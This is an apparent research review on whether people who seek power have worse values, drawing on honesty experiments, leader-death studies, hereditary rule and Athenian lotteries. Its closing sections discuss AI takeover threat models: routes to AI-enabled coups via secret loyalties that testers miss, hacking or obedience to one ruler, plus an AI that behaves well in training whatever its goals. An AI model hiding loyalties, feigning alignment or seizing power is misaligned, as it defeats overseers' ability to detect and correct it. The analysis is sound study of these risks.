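A more serious limitation is that the advertisement didn't offer anybody power. Applicants could not know whether they would be guards, and most of them probably expected to be prisoners. Carnahan and McFarland reply that the public has a similar image of guards and prisoners. When they asked 42 male students how most people see each group, the students rated both as more aggressive, manipulative and dominating than the average man. That explains how the advertisement could attract aggressive men whichever role they expected.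 But it also means the study is better evidence for Hayek's claim that harsh work puts off the scrupulous than for the claim that power attracts the cruel.

Nobody can now test the men who applied in 1971, but Carnahan and McFarland point out that the Stanford participants averaged about 4.57 on an old authoritarianism scale. The scale's developers had found averages of 3.78 among 2,099 people and 4.73 among San Quentin prison inmates. They published those figures in 1950, so the comparison spans two decades as well as different groups. It still casts some doubt on the claim that the Stanford guards were a random sample of decent young men.

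### Spending to become a candidate

Fehrler, Fischbacher and Schneider (2020), in *Honesty and Self-Selection into Cheap Talk*, ran simulated elections with 308 participants in a German laboratory. Each group of seven had three voters and four politicians, split between two parties. Politicians began each round with 100 points and could spend some of them seeking their party's nomination. The more they spent relative to their rival in the same party, the better their chance of being nominated. The two candidates then each promised the voters a share of 270 points, but the winner could give them any amount, regardless of the promise.

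Every politician had to enter a promise and a final payment before learning who had won. The experimenters could therefore see what the losers would have done in office, which nobody can observe in a real election.

Politicians who spent more to get nominated gave the voters less and told bigger lies. Each extra point of spending went with 0.62 fewer points for the voters and a 0.75-point increase in the size of the lie. At that rate, a politician who spent 20 points would give the voters about 131, and one who spent 80 would give them about 94. The pattern was the same in rounds where politicians didn't have to pay what they had bid, so trying to recover their costs doesn't fully explain it.

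The effect on the voters was small. Fehrler and colleagues calculate that nominees would hand over about 9% less than the people they beat, and that voters lost about 4.5% compared with choosing each nominee by coin toss. One reason is that someone who spent slightly less than a rival had almost the same chance of winning. If the higher spender had always won, winners would have handed over around 30% less than losers.

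This experiment measures the correlation in the probability model more directly than any questionnaire, because everyone's effort to gain power and conduct in power were both observable. Spending accounted for about 3% of the variation in payments to voters, a correlation of roughly −0.17. If effort alone decided who got power, a correlation of that size would put the most powerful 1% almost half a standard deviation below average in generosity.

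The experiment also compares two motives from the economic models. Selfish politicians had a reason to spend heavily to win the 270 points for themselves, and generous ones had a reason to spend heavily to keep the points from a selfish rival. On average, the selfish motive was stronger. However, the analysis fits a straight line, which could miss the U-shape that Bernheim and Kartik predict. The experiment's design also made the office worth more to selfish people, since it mainly offered money that the winner could keep.

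In a second version, voters could see how much each candidate had spent. They expected less from heavy spenders and voted for them less often, treating eagerness as a bad sign. The gap between nominees and the people they beat fell to 0.6 points, which is not significantly different from zero. But the link between spending and payments was not significantly weaker than in the first version, and voters did not receive significantly more on average. Fehrler and colleagues call the evidence on transparency inconclusive.

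### Dice games in India and Denmark

A third approach is to test honesty in students who are about to choose a career. Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, recruited 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and recorded the results, earning half a rupee per point. Honest reports would average about 147 points. The actual average was 168, and about a third reported totals that fewer than one honest student in a hundred would reach.

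The students who reported higher totals were more interested in working for the government. One standard deviation more points went with a 4.2 percentage point higher chance of preferring a government job. Students who kept more money for themselves when they could have given it to charity were also likelier to want one, by a similar margin. Intelligence made no difference to either result, so a harder entrance exam would neither keep the cheats out nor let more of them in. (A different game, in which students could lie to one another for money, did not predict career plans at all.)

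There is some evidence that cheating at dice is related to misconduct at work. Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses whose attendance other researchers had been checking with surprise visits for two years. Nurses who reported above-median totals were about 7 percentage points more likely than the others to be absent when they should have been at work. Their totals did not predict whether doctors at the same clinics were absent, which suggests that the result isn't due to some clinics being badly run. The nurses played for sweets instead of cash, and they played after most of the visits, so the result mostly links the task to past absence and is weaker evidence that it predicts future absence. The study is still useful because few laboratory measures of character have been checked against real misconduct.

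The result in Denmark was the opposite. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2018) tested 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. Most of the country's senior officials come from these three subjects. In each of 40 rounds, students thought of a number from 1 to 6, watched a die roll on a screen, and then reported the number they had thought of. A match paid 2 kroner, about 33 cents.

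A match happens by chance one time in six. To estimate how often a student cheated, Barfort and colleagues took the share of rounds with a reported match, subtracted one sixth, and multiplied by 6/5. A student who reported 20 matches in 40 rounds would have a cheat rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

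The two results are about equally weak. The Danish gap is a quarter of a standard deviation, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.13 between cheating and wanting a public career. The Indian figures imply a correlation of roughly +0.1.

Both studies also rely mainly on what students said they wanted, and many people who would like a government job never get one. Barfort and colleagues followed 155 of their students into work by the end of 2017. The difference in cheating was about the same by actual job as by stated preference, but with so few people the estimate was not statistically significant. Only 29% of the invited students took part, though adjusting for how they differed from the rest did not change the result.

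### Jobs attract the people they reward

The leading explanation for the reversal is that people choose jobs partly by what they expect to get out of them. A government post is worth more to someone willing to take bribes if officials in that country take them. In a country where officials don't, a dishonest person can do better elsewhere, and an honest one can enjoy working among colleagues he respects. *A formal model of corruption, dishonesty and selection into public service* (2015) describes both situations as self-sustaining, because the people a corrupt service attracts keep it corrupt.

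An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A private job is worth 100 to everybody, and a public job pays 90. A dishonest official can also collect bribes, but honest colleagues get in the way, so the bribes are worth 30 times the share of colleagues who are dishonest. An honest official gets satisfaction worth 20 times the share who are honest. If 80% of officials are dishonest, the public job is worth 114 to a dishonest person and 94 to an honest one, so only dishonest people apply. If 20% are dishonest, the job is worth 96 to a dishonest person and 106 to an honest one, so only honest people apply. As in Caselli and Morelli's model, two countries can end up in these opposite situations even if they differ only in their histories.

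The evidence for this account is mostly the pattern it was designed to explain. Barfort and colleagues say their experiment could not test it, because all their students faced the same level of corruption. Studies in other countries give it mixed support. *Self-Selection into Corrupt Judiciaries* (Gans-Morse, 2022) compared students at an elite law academy in Ukraine, where corruption is common. Those who hoped to become judges, prosecutors or investigators were less altruistic and more willing to cheat and bribe in experimental games than those heading for private practice. Of the career studies, this is the most relevant to power in the strict sense, since a prosecutor can ruin a person's life and a tax clerk usually can't.

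But results from Russia don't fit this pattern. *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption is Widespread* (Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues, 2021) reports similar games at two Russian universities, where the students who wanted public jobs cheated and bribed less and were more altruistic. If those students are typical, Russian officials become corrupt after they join. PONARS Eurasia's *Self-Selection into the Public Sector When Corruption Is Widespread* calls this result paradoxical. The result shows that you can't tell from how corrupt a country is whether its applicants for public jobs will be more or less honest than their peers.

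Larger comparisons don't settle the matter either. *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector* reports dice games with 1,091 prospective public employees in ten countries, who cheated more where corruption was worse. The same pattern would appear without self-selection if everyone in the more corrupt countries cheated more. *Public-Sector Honesty and Corruption* draws on a field experiment with more than 17,000 trials in 40 countries. Overall, public employees were as honest as private ones, though the difference varied a good deal by country. These employees already had their jobs, so the comparison mixes the effects of choosing the work with the effects of doing it.

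Ordinary pay may explain part of the reversal, even without bribes. Private employers in Denmark pay new graduates in these subjects about 5,000 kroner a month more than the state does, while many poorer countries pay officials more than they could earn privately. The Danish students who cheated most cared more about money and were especially keen on finance, the best-paid option. Differences in generosity and in concern about pay accounted for about 30% of the gap in cheating between the would-be officials and the other students.

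Barfort and colleagues also asked the students which job they would take at nine different pay gaps. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner more, the students who still chose the public one cheated 31% of the time, against 43% for the others. The difference shrank as public pay rose, and once the public job paid 10,000 kroner more, the students who chose it cheated more than the others. The choices were hypothetical, but they support Bernheim and Kartik's fear that higher salaries attract people who care most about money. They also show that, in the same group of people, dishonesty can be positively or negatively correlated with choosing public service, depending on the pay.

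Power over others may work like a salary in this respect. A post with few checks offers much more to someone who enjoys domination than to someone who doesn't. The Danish result therefore gives little reason to expect honest people to also be the keenest applicants for an unaccountable job.

### Changing who comes forward

If a job's reputation affects who wants it, describing the job differently might change who applies. In *Good Politicians*, Saad Gulzar and Muhammad Yasir Khan tested this before village council elections in Pakistan. They told some villagers that office was a way to help other people, and others that it brought personal respect and status. Villagers who heard about helping others were more likely to stand and more likely to win. Where the message had been about helping, policy after the election was also closer to what citizens had asked for.

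This evidence is rare and valuable because it covers the effects of an appeal from the decision to run through to what the winners did. The appeal to public spirit also drew more candidates than the appeal to status, which counts against the idea that politics can only recruit through ambition.

The experiment can't show whether better people came forward or the same sort of people behaved better. Someone who stands for office after a conversation about helping the village may feel bound by it later. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by recruiting each candidate with one of the two messages, then giving a random half of the winners the other message after the election. If only the first message mattered, it must have changed who ran. Village councils also have modest powers, and an appeal to public spirit would presumably do less to change who runs for a post that could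 make its holder rich.

Governments have some of the same freedom when they recruit staff. Hanna and Wang cite two earlier field experiments in which changing the recruitment information attracted more able applicants to public jobs who were no less public-spirited. Neither experiment measured honesty, the trait that was the problem in Hanna and Wang's own dice game. Hanna and Wang suggest choosing applicants partly on character, but warn that the test must not be obvious. In their data, answers to direct questions about bribery predicted nothing useful, and candidates who knew that the dice game was an honesty test would presumably not cheat during it.

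### Giving people power at random

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan et al., 2015) randomly assigned power in a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the others must accept it. Leaders could choose a division that was good for the whole group, or one that gave the leader more but shrank the total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders were more likely to take the selfish options when they had more followers or a wider range of options. The second, with 240 participants, measured leaders' honesty beforehand, then tracked their choices over several rounds. Honest leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Abuse was most common among leaders who had a lot of power and high natural levels of testosterone.

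The study therefore found both a difference between people and an effect of power in the same game. But the effect of power may come from opportunity rather than from changed values, because a leader with more followers has more to gain from taking a little from each. To distinguish the two explanations, former leaders and former followers could play the same game on equal terms after the leaders had stepped down. If the former leaders still took more, power would have had a lasting effect on them.

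Many psychologists have instead tried to make people feel powerful without giving them any power. In the usual method, called power priming, participants write about a time when they had power over somebody, or when somebody had power over them. An influential experiment suggested that people primed with power are worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated it in *Many Labs 3*, which tested ten psychological findings at 20 universities and online, with more than 3,000 participants overall. They did not find the effect. One failed replication doesn't discredit every power-priming study, but this one was far larger than the original experiment. The method is also a weak substitute for real power, because writing about having power doesn't give participants control over anyone.

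Even apart from who volunteered, the Stanford experiment is weaker evidence that power changes people than its fame suggests. As Carnahan and McFarland note, critics have long objected that the experimenters' instructions practically gave the guards permission to degrade the prisoners. *Rethinking the nature of cruelty* proposes instead that people in such roles turn cruel when a leader persuades them that they belong to a group with a noble cause and that cruelty serves it. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, which reviews newly released evidence from the experiment, likewise concludes that absolute control over others does not necessarily produce cruelty by itself. If that is right, the experiment shows what followers will do for a persuasive superior, but it provides little evidence about how power affects a ruler who has no superior.

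Roles do not seem to improve people much either. *Public sector culture does not increase honest behavior* bases the finding in its title on randomised trials in five countries. Among the Indian nurses, those who had worked longer for the government did report higher dice totals. Government service may corrupt its staff, but it could also be that honest nurses leave, or that the older ones were always more inclined to cheat.

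### Selection weighed against change

The experiments give stronger evidence that people's values affect whether they seek power than that power changes their values. Researchers in several countries have measured dishonesty or selfishness with real money before people held any office, and have repeatedly found that it is related to who wants the office. More dishonest or selfish people were more likely to want it in India, Ukraine and the German laboratory, but less likely in Denmark and Russia. No experiment discussed here shows that holding power changed what anyone would do after losing it.

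Having power may affect leaders' conduct more than who is chosen to lead. Bendahan and colleagues assigned power at random and found that leaders with more power abused it more, so choosing better people would not have removed the problem. If extra power makes everyone behave worse by the same amount, a kind leader is still better than a cruel one, and selection matters as much as before. If it brings everyone down to the same low level, selection hardly matters for the most powerful positions. The finding that honesty did not protect leaders is compatible with both possibilities.

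In a bribery experiment that Hanna and Wang describe, Armantier and Boly compared Canadian students with people in Burkina Faso who were hired for the same task and didn't know they were in an experiment. The students were more corruptible when the bribe was ordinary, but the two groups behaved alike when it was large enough. Differences in character that show up over small sums may therefore vanish over large ones. They may also grow, because a person who wouldn't bother to cheat for a small sum might do so for a large one.

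The sums in these experiments were small. A student in Bangalore who claimed 42 sixes made about $1.20 more than an honest one could expect. Barfort and colleagues tried different payoffs in pilot studies and saw no change in cheating, but a university can't vary the stakes over anything close to the range that matters. The German office-holders could keep up to 54 euros, a decent reward for an evening but too little to make someone betray a friend. The study of absent nurses best answers this objection, since they were drawing real salaries for days they hadn't worked, though they had far less at stake than someone commanding an army.

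Small stakes also change who competes. Anyone can spend 80 points on a nomination, but seeking high office takes years of work and often means losing friends, privacy and sometimes safety. People willing to accept this may be much more selfish than the participants who spent the most points, or much more devoted to a cause. The participants also faced no flatterers, armed rivals, or citizens who might take revenge if they stepped down. Every leader had to give up power when the session ended, so none of these experiments tested who would have refused.

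## Rulers who sought power and rulers who did not

Rulers face higher stakes than participants in laboratory experiments, and they have come to power in very different ways. Some fought for it for decades, while others inherited it, as Carlos II of Spain did as a young child. If people who seek power have worse values, rulers who fought for their positions should on average have treated people worse than rulers who inherited theirs.

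Almost nobody has measured rulers' values, so researchers mostly compare results such as economic growth, territory and war. Those results are evidence about a ruler only if rulers affect them. Tolstoy thought so-called great men had no real influence on events.

### When a ruler dies by chance

When growth changes after a change of leader, that is weak evidence by itself that the leader caused it, because the economy also affects who rules. Booms help incumbents win elections and make coups less likely. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, avoided this problem by studying only leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. Their data cover 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 105 who died in office, assassins killed 28, and there were enough economic data to study 57 of the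 others.

Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after. The variance of the change was 31% higher than it would be if leaders made no difference, in which case growth should change about as much across these dates as across any others in the same country. They estimate from this excess that a leader one standard deviation better for growth than average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make an economy 16% larger after a decade. When they ran the same test on dates five or six years before each death, they found nothing unusual.

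The effect came from autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year after he died. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. Among autocracies, Jones and Olken found an effect in regimes without political parties but none in regimes with them. This fits Hume's view that a ruler's personal qualities matter more when one person holds the power.

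This does not show that autocrats, or any other kind of ruler, are bad, because the test detects changes in either direction, and on average growth neither rose nor fell after a leader's death. Autocrats who had seized power in a coup seem to have affected growth more than other autocrats, though the two statistical tests differ on how much more. That could happen if some were disastrous and others unusually good. Jones and Olken also found that a leader's time in office did not predict how growth changed after the leader's death. If power steadily corrupted rulers in ways that hurt the economy, growth should have recovered most after the longest reigns.

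Growth figures are also too noisy to rank individual rulers. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant.

Assassinations allow a similar test for political change. Assassins don't choose their moment at random, but luck often decides whether they succeed. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near the spot where he had been speaking. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss*, therefore compared successful attempts with failed ones. According to Reason's *Kill Joy*, they found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Autocracies were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after a successful attempt on their leader than in the year after a failed one. Assassinations made little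 difference in democracies.

Part of that gap may come from the failed assassinations, since an autocrat who survives a shooting has both a motive and an excuse to tighten his control. Even so, in roughly one case in eight, whether the country moved towards democracy seems to have depended on the assassin's luck.

### Rulers who inherited power

Heirs do not compete for their position in the usual way, so selection should have affected their values less. Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017), in *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, collected the family backgrounds of 2,097 leaders from 197 countries between 1874 and 2004. They counted leaders as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also led the country, and 6.4% of the leaders met this definition.

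In countries with weak constraints on the ruler, growth averaged 0.89% a year under non-hereditary leaders and about 2% under hereditary ones. It was also about 2% in countries with strong constraints, whether or not the leader had inherited power. Besley and Reynal-Querol still found higher growth under hereditary leaders with weak constraints when they compared leaders of the same country, and when they adjusted for age and time in office. Ratings of contract enforcement and infrastructure showed the same pattern, but a range of other policy measures did not.

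Besley and Reynal-Querol explain this without assuming that rulers who did not seek power had better characters. In their model, all rulers are equally selfish. Governing well takes effort, and a ruler makes the effort only if it helps his child succeed him. The people who choose the next ruler, such as army officers or nobles, accept a popular heir in any case but an unpopular one only if the parent governed well.

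Suppose that the ruler values seeing his child in power at 30 and avoiding the effort of governing well at 10. If the child has a 50% chance of being popular, governing well raises the chance of succession from 50% to 100%. That increase is worth 15 to him, so he makes the effort. If the child has an 80% chance of being popular, governing well raises the chance of succession only from 80% to 100%. That increase is worth 6, so he doesn't make the effort.

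Besley and Reynal-Querol warn against reading their growth results as causal. They also found that hereditary rule was more likely to end when growth was poor. The worst dynasties may therefore have lost power early, leaving fewer bad hereditary rulers in their data.

European monarchs come closer to a natural experiment. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied 339 reigns in 13 states between about 1000 and 1800. They used grades from Frederick Adams Woods, a biologist who in 1913 rated monarchs' intellect and their states' performance. Woods may have thought a king clever because his kingdom prospered, so they looked for something that affected a state's fortunes only through its ruler's ability, and chose inbreeding. Royal families married relatives for generations without knowing the harm it did, and the rules of succession put the children on the throne regardless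 of ability. The parents of Carlos II of Spain were uncle and niece, but their ancestors had intermarried so often that he was slightly more inbred than a child of siblings. He did not talk until he was four or walk until eight.

The results imply that a monarch one standard deviation more able than another ruler of the same state expanded its territory by 16% more and its urban population by 14% more during his reign. Ability made almost no difference where parliaments or other bodies substantially limited the monarch's authority.

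These grades measure ability rather than good values, and Woods tried to leave moral traits out of them. Conquest also counts as success in the outcomes. As crown prince, Frederick the Great of Prussia wrote a book attacking Machiavelli's advice to rulers. A few months after inheriting the throne in 1740, he invaded Silesia, which appears in the data as a gain for Prussia.

In a 1906 book, Woods had also graded members of royal families on their moral qualities. Comparing heirs with usurpers on moral grades would test the hypothesis more directly. But Woods believed that virtue ran in successful families, so someone else would have to redo the grading.

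### Former rebels

Other rulers took up arms against a government before they led one. *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2014) draws on the life histories of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. Former rebels and leaders who had served in the armed forces but never seen combat were among the most likely to start wars and smaller military disputes. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015) found that former rebels were also especially likely to seek nuclear weapons.

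People who fight for power may care less about the lives of others, which would explain these findings, but there are other explanations. People who join a rebellion accept risks that most people refuse, and they may keep taking risks in office whatever their values. Rebels who win have also learned that force works, and they often take over new or divided states with hostile neighbours, where any leader would be more likely to fight. The result for soldiers who never saw combat suggests that a leader's experience of war matters separately from any desire for power, since people can serve in a peacetime army without overthrowing a government.

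Willingness to use force is a poor measure of a person's values. Nelson Mandela helped found the armed wing of the African National Congress, but he stepped down after one term as president.

### Hoppe's case for the accident of birth

The anarcho-capitalist economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe argues in Mises Wire's *Why Democracy Rewards Bad People* that choosing rulers by birth is safer than electing them. He writes that competition is good when people compete to make something useful, but not when they compete to swindle. He regards government as a business that takes people's property, so he thinks opening it to everyone only makes it better at taking. In his view, elections favour demagogues with few scruples, and a "good or harmless person" has almost no chance of winning high office. Hoppe grants that a prince who inherits power may be dangerous, but says he may also be a "harmless dilettante"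 or even a good man, and that a relative may remove or murder him if he puts the dynasty at risk.

Hoppe is right that hereditary succession weakens the link between values and power. A dynasty usually begins with someone who fought for the throne, but the founder's influence on later rulers' values should fade. In the bell-curve model with r = −0.3, a one-in-a-million founder's values average 1.48 standard deviations below the mean. If the correlation between parents' and children's values is 0.3 (an invented figure) and the other parent is average, the founder's child averages 0.44 below the mean and the grandchild 0.13.

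The growth data support him only in part. In Besley and Reynal-Querol's figures, economies grew faster under hereditary rulers than under other rulers who faced few constraints, including military dictators. They grew no faster than under leaders who faced strong constraints, such as working courts and a legislature, as leaders do in most established democracies. His claim about elections also fits badly with the German state elections, where winning candidates scored slightly lower on dark traits than losing ones, although that evidence is weak.

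The dilettantes also did harm. Woods rated 128 of the 339 monarchs as clearly incapable and 123 as clearly capable. Ottinger and Voigtländer found that less capable monarchs got into more foreign wars and won a smaller share of their battles. Public finances, law and order, and ordinary people's living conditions were also worse under them. Carlos II may never have wished anyone ill, but he could neither choose good ministers nor keep them in power, and Spain declined. When he died without an heir, other powers fought over his throne.

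Hereditary rule does not end contests for power. *Path Dependence in European Development* finds that regions where medieval ruling families were more likely to run short of male heirs are poorer today, and attributes this to wars of succession. Heirs could also fight when there were plenty of them. For generations the sons of Ottoman sultans fought one another for the throne, and new sultans had their brothers killed. Mehmed III had 19 of his put to death in 1595. Sultans of that period had often both inherited power and fought for it. The family check that Hoppe describes also leaves room for such contests, because the relative who is willing to murder a bad king may well become the next one.

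### Choosing officials by lot in Athens

Ancient Athens filled most public offices by lot, which made ambition much less useful for gaining office. These offices included the 500 seats on the Council, which prepared business for the assembly of citizens. Councillors had to be at least 30, held office for a year, and could serve no more than twice.

When officials are chosen by lottery, the keenest candidate has the same chance as any other. But keen people may still be more likely to become candidates unless no one can refuse to serve, and Athens generally drew lots among men who were willing. Even so, these volunteers can't all have been unusually ambitious, because a large share of the citizens old enough for the Council served on it at some point. In the fourth century BC there were perhaps 20,000 such citizens, and the Council had 500 seats to fill every year.

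The bell-curve model gives a rough idea of how much a lottery among volunteers could help. Suppose that r = −0.3, the keenest tenth of citizens volunteer, and one in a hundred volunteers gets a seat. The officials' values would average 0.53 standard deviations below the mean if a lottery filled the seats, and 1.01 below if the keenest volunteers got them.

The Athenians did not trust the lottery on its own, so they questioned officials before they took up their posts, audited them afterwards, and divided most jobs among boards. They elected their generals because they thought some work too important to leave to chance. Pericles was elected general year after year, so ambitious men could still reach the posts that gave one man the most influence. Women, slaves and resident foreigners could not hold any office.

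Socrates, who otherwise kept out of politics, was serving on the Athenian Council, whose members were chosen by lot, in 406 BC when the assembly wanted to try a group of generals together, which was illegal. By Plato's account, he was the only presiding councillor to oppose it. The assembly condemned the generals anyway. The lottery had put a man of unusual restraint in office, but with too little power to protect them. Athens never chose a sole ruler by lot, so we can't learn from its history how a ruler chosen that way would behave.

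### Why the routes are hard to compare

There are few rulers to compare. Besley and Reynal-Querol's percentages imply only about 120 periods in office by hereditary leaders under weak constraints, and rulers from the same dynasty are not independent cases.

We also see only how the rebels who won went on to rule. If they were harsh, it may be because harsh people rebel or because harsh rebels win. Counting years in power instead of individual rulers can also make rulers look worse if ruthless ones last longer. In a count of years, one ruthless ruler who lasts 30 years counts as much as six decent ones who last five years each.

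Circumstances also explain part of any ruler's record. A rebel who wins a long war often inherits a ruined economy, while a crown prince may inherit a rich one. Mozambique's growth figures under Machel look terrible, and his policies probably deserve much of the blame. But most of the Portuguese settlers fled when he took over, and hostile neighbouring governments backed the insurgency against him.

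Fear of overthrow may explain cruelty that looks like bad character. Quillette quotes Machiavelli's warning that a prince, "especially a new one", must often act against humanity and religion to keep his state. Custom supports an heir's claim, whereas a usurper has just shown everyone around him that the throne can be taken by force. Two people with identical values might therefore rule very differently, and a usurper who became secure might have less reason to be cruel. Researchers could try comparing heirs and usurpers who faced equally serious threats, but cruelty also makes enemies, so a cruel ruler partly causes the threat he faces.

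Famous examples can't settle whether people who seek power have worse values, because there are examples on both sides. George Washington led a rebellion, then gave up his command in 1783 and the presidency in 1797. Bashar al-Assad was training as an eye doctor in London when his elder brother died in a car crash, making him heir to the dictatorship in Syria. His forces later bombed Syrian cities. Both cases count against the hypothesis, but its supporters can cite Stalin, who sought power, and a mild-mannered king who inherited it. In *The New Machiavelli Part II*, Turchin accuses *The Dictator's Handbook*, a popular book on how rulers keep power, of cherry-picking corrupt leaders. He notes that Frederick the Great made the same complaint about Machiavelli.

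Washington is famous partly because so few victors have given up power as he did. But even with r = −0.3, the bell-curve model predicts that about 30 of 500 one-in-a-million rulers would have better values than the average citizen. A fair test would need a complete list of rulers, drawn up before anyone looked at how they had behaved.

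## Arguments about a few people controlling advanced AI

A small group that wanted to rule through AI instead of soldiers and officials would first need control of a country's military AI systems. 80,000 Hours describes three ways to get it: developers might train the systems to obey the head of state instead of the law, insiders at an AI company might build in a secret loyalty that testers fail to find, or the group might hack the systems. The group might not need to control every system, since some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out of it. Once in power, the group could replace police officers, tax collectors and clerks with AI. No one would be left to refuse an order to shoot protesters, and strikes would not hurt a government that didn't need workers. The ruler's death might change little, because AI systems could go on enforcing his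 wishes.

AI workers could also change who wins a struggle for power. Disagreeable people had no advantage in Anderson's samples, apparently because people needed their colleagues' goodwill to gain power. Someone plotting to seize power with a loyal AI workforce would need that goodwill much less, so Anderson's finding, the most reassuring evidence about who rises in organisations, may not apply.

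### People and AI systems that would seize power

Many AI safety researchers worry about AI systems taking control for themselves. Tom Davidson argues in a note for Forethought, a research organisation, that a takeover by a person using AI might be worse.

Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI system. Evolution and ordinary life have rewarded people for selfishness when they could get away with it. Developers reward AI models for being honest and helpful, and can monitor a model far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. Davidson found the models of early 2025 kinder, more patient and more honest than people usually are. He expected later systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

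But the average person would not take over the world, and perhaps the average AI system wouldn't either, so he compares only the people and AI systems that would. He draws one curve for people's values and one for AI systems' values, on a scale from evil to saintly. The AI curve has a better average but is much wider, because we know little about what future AI systems will value. A line towards the evil end marks how bad the values of a person or AI system must be before they would seize power.

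A wider spread can outweigh a better average, as with the two hypothetical countries earlier. Suppose people's values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AI systems' values average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, and any person or AI system below −2 seizes power. The people who seize power then average −2.4, and the AI systems that do so average −2.9.

Davidson then corrects this view, arguing that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on restraint, meaning respect for laws, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on long-term goals. Someone with excellent goals but no restraint would also see the advantages of taking over. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good goals.

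How much this correction helps AI in the comparison depends on how strongly restraint and goals are correlated. The following example keeps the same averages and spreads but assumes that the least restrained 1% of each group seize power. If the correlation is 0.3 in both groups, the people who seize power average −0.8 in goals and the AI systems average −0.6, so the AI takeover is slightly better. If the correlation is 0.5, the people average −1.3 and the AI systems average −1.7, so the human takeover is better. These averages are this report's own calculations, and nobody has measured the correlation in either group.

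Davidson gives reasons why people who seize power might be especially bad. Humans vary enormously in kindness, and he expects whoever seizes power to be self-obsessed, with strong dark traits. People also enjoy revenge, and developers have no reason to teach AI systems to enjoy it. He thinks people are more likely than AI systems to make mistakes about threats and commitments, though a ruler who followed AI advice might avoid them. However, a ruler who already had everything would have less to gain by mistreating anyone. Overall, he leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. Forethought published the argument as a rough note and has limited confidence in it.

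Readers who discussed Forethought's note on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, mostly disputed the assumption that AI systems would have good values. One argued that a sufficiently capable system would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns the reward. Another, evhub, thought Davidson was right only if alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) is easy. Davidson asked whether difficult alignment would make a takeover worse or only more likely, and evhub answered that it would do both. If so, a takeover would be evidence that alignment was hard and that the AI system's goals were bad. Davidson partly agrees. He expects future models to learn mostly from automated tasks such as programming, which reward productivity instead of kindness, and thinks they might therefore waste large parts of the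 future.

Another objection was that AI systems are much more likely than people are to cause human extinction, since hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out. A sceptic replied that no human has ever been able to live without needing other people. Hitler protected his inner circle while he needed it, but a ruler who could replace people with AI companions he liked better might let nearly everyone die. Others doubted this, because most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, even if they only want to be feared.

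Davidson's claims about people also need qualifying. His distinction between restraint and goals applies to them because someone might seize power out of fear that a rival is about to. 80,000 Hours mentions a leader who reluctantly takes power as the lesser evil, but considers this unlikely. How someone gains power also matters. One of Davidson's readers pointed out that anyone who steals an AI model from a company has already shown a willingness to break in. Good security would leave less alarming people in control, which would favour the human side of the comparison.

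Davidson gives good reasons not to assume that human control is the safer outcome. His ranking is much less certain, because it could reverse if alignment is hard or if AI systems that lack restraint also tend to have bad goals.

### What secure power might do to a ruler

Seth Herd is more optimistic about human rulers. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, he argues that powerful people have temperaments only modestly worse than average, "enough to worry about but not despair over". He disagrees with the pessimists mainly about how power changes people, and writes that "secure power probably purifies". Every ruler so far could lose power, often along with his life, and had advisers with reasons to lie to him. Herd thinks a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be completely safe, could learn the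 truth about anything by asking, and would have centuries to think. He expects most people to become kinder in those conditions.

Herd argues from history that rulers have mostly caused suffering through ignorance, fear or greed, and seldom for its own sake. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev to triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo to get rubber. Russian nobles exploited their serfs for money but, in Herd's account, were rarely sadistic. He says that everything he knows about Russian serfdom comes from asking AI models. He argues that a ruler with superintelligence would gain nothing from such abuses and could make all his subjects rich at almost no cost to himself.

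Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under a single ruler at 90–99%. He estimates a 1–10% chance that the ruler, coming from the people most likely to gain control, would be truly horrible, and says he is very uncertain. His forecast concerns the long run, and he accepts the first years or decades could be rough.

Abundance would change which differences in rulers' values matter. Today, a ruler who cares slightly about strangers behaves very differently from one who cares a great deal, because helping strangers is expensive. If each could make everyone on Earth rich with a millionth of his resources, both would probably do it. Even if rulers tend to care less about strangers than other people do, this would then do limited harm, as long as they still cared a little. But abundance wouldn't make a ruler who wants people to suffer any safer, and it might not help if a ruler's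 own projects could absorb unlimited resources.

One reader of Herd's essay thought that he had described evil and then excused it. The reader argued that most cruel people hurt others because they get some money or pleasure from it and don't mind the harm, but that they don't sacrifice much to do it. Superintelligence might remove the money motive, but a ruler could still enjoy hurting people. Herd replied that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, and that this is enough for a good future on average.

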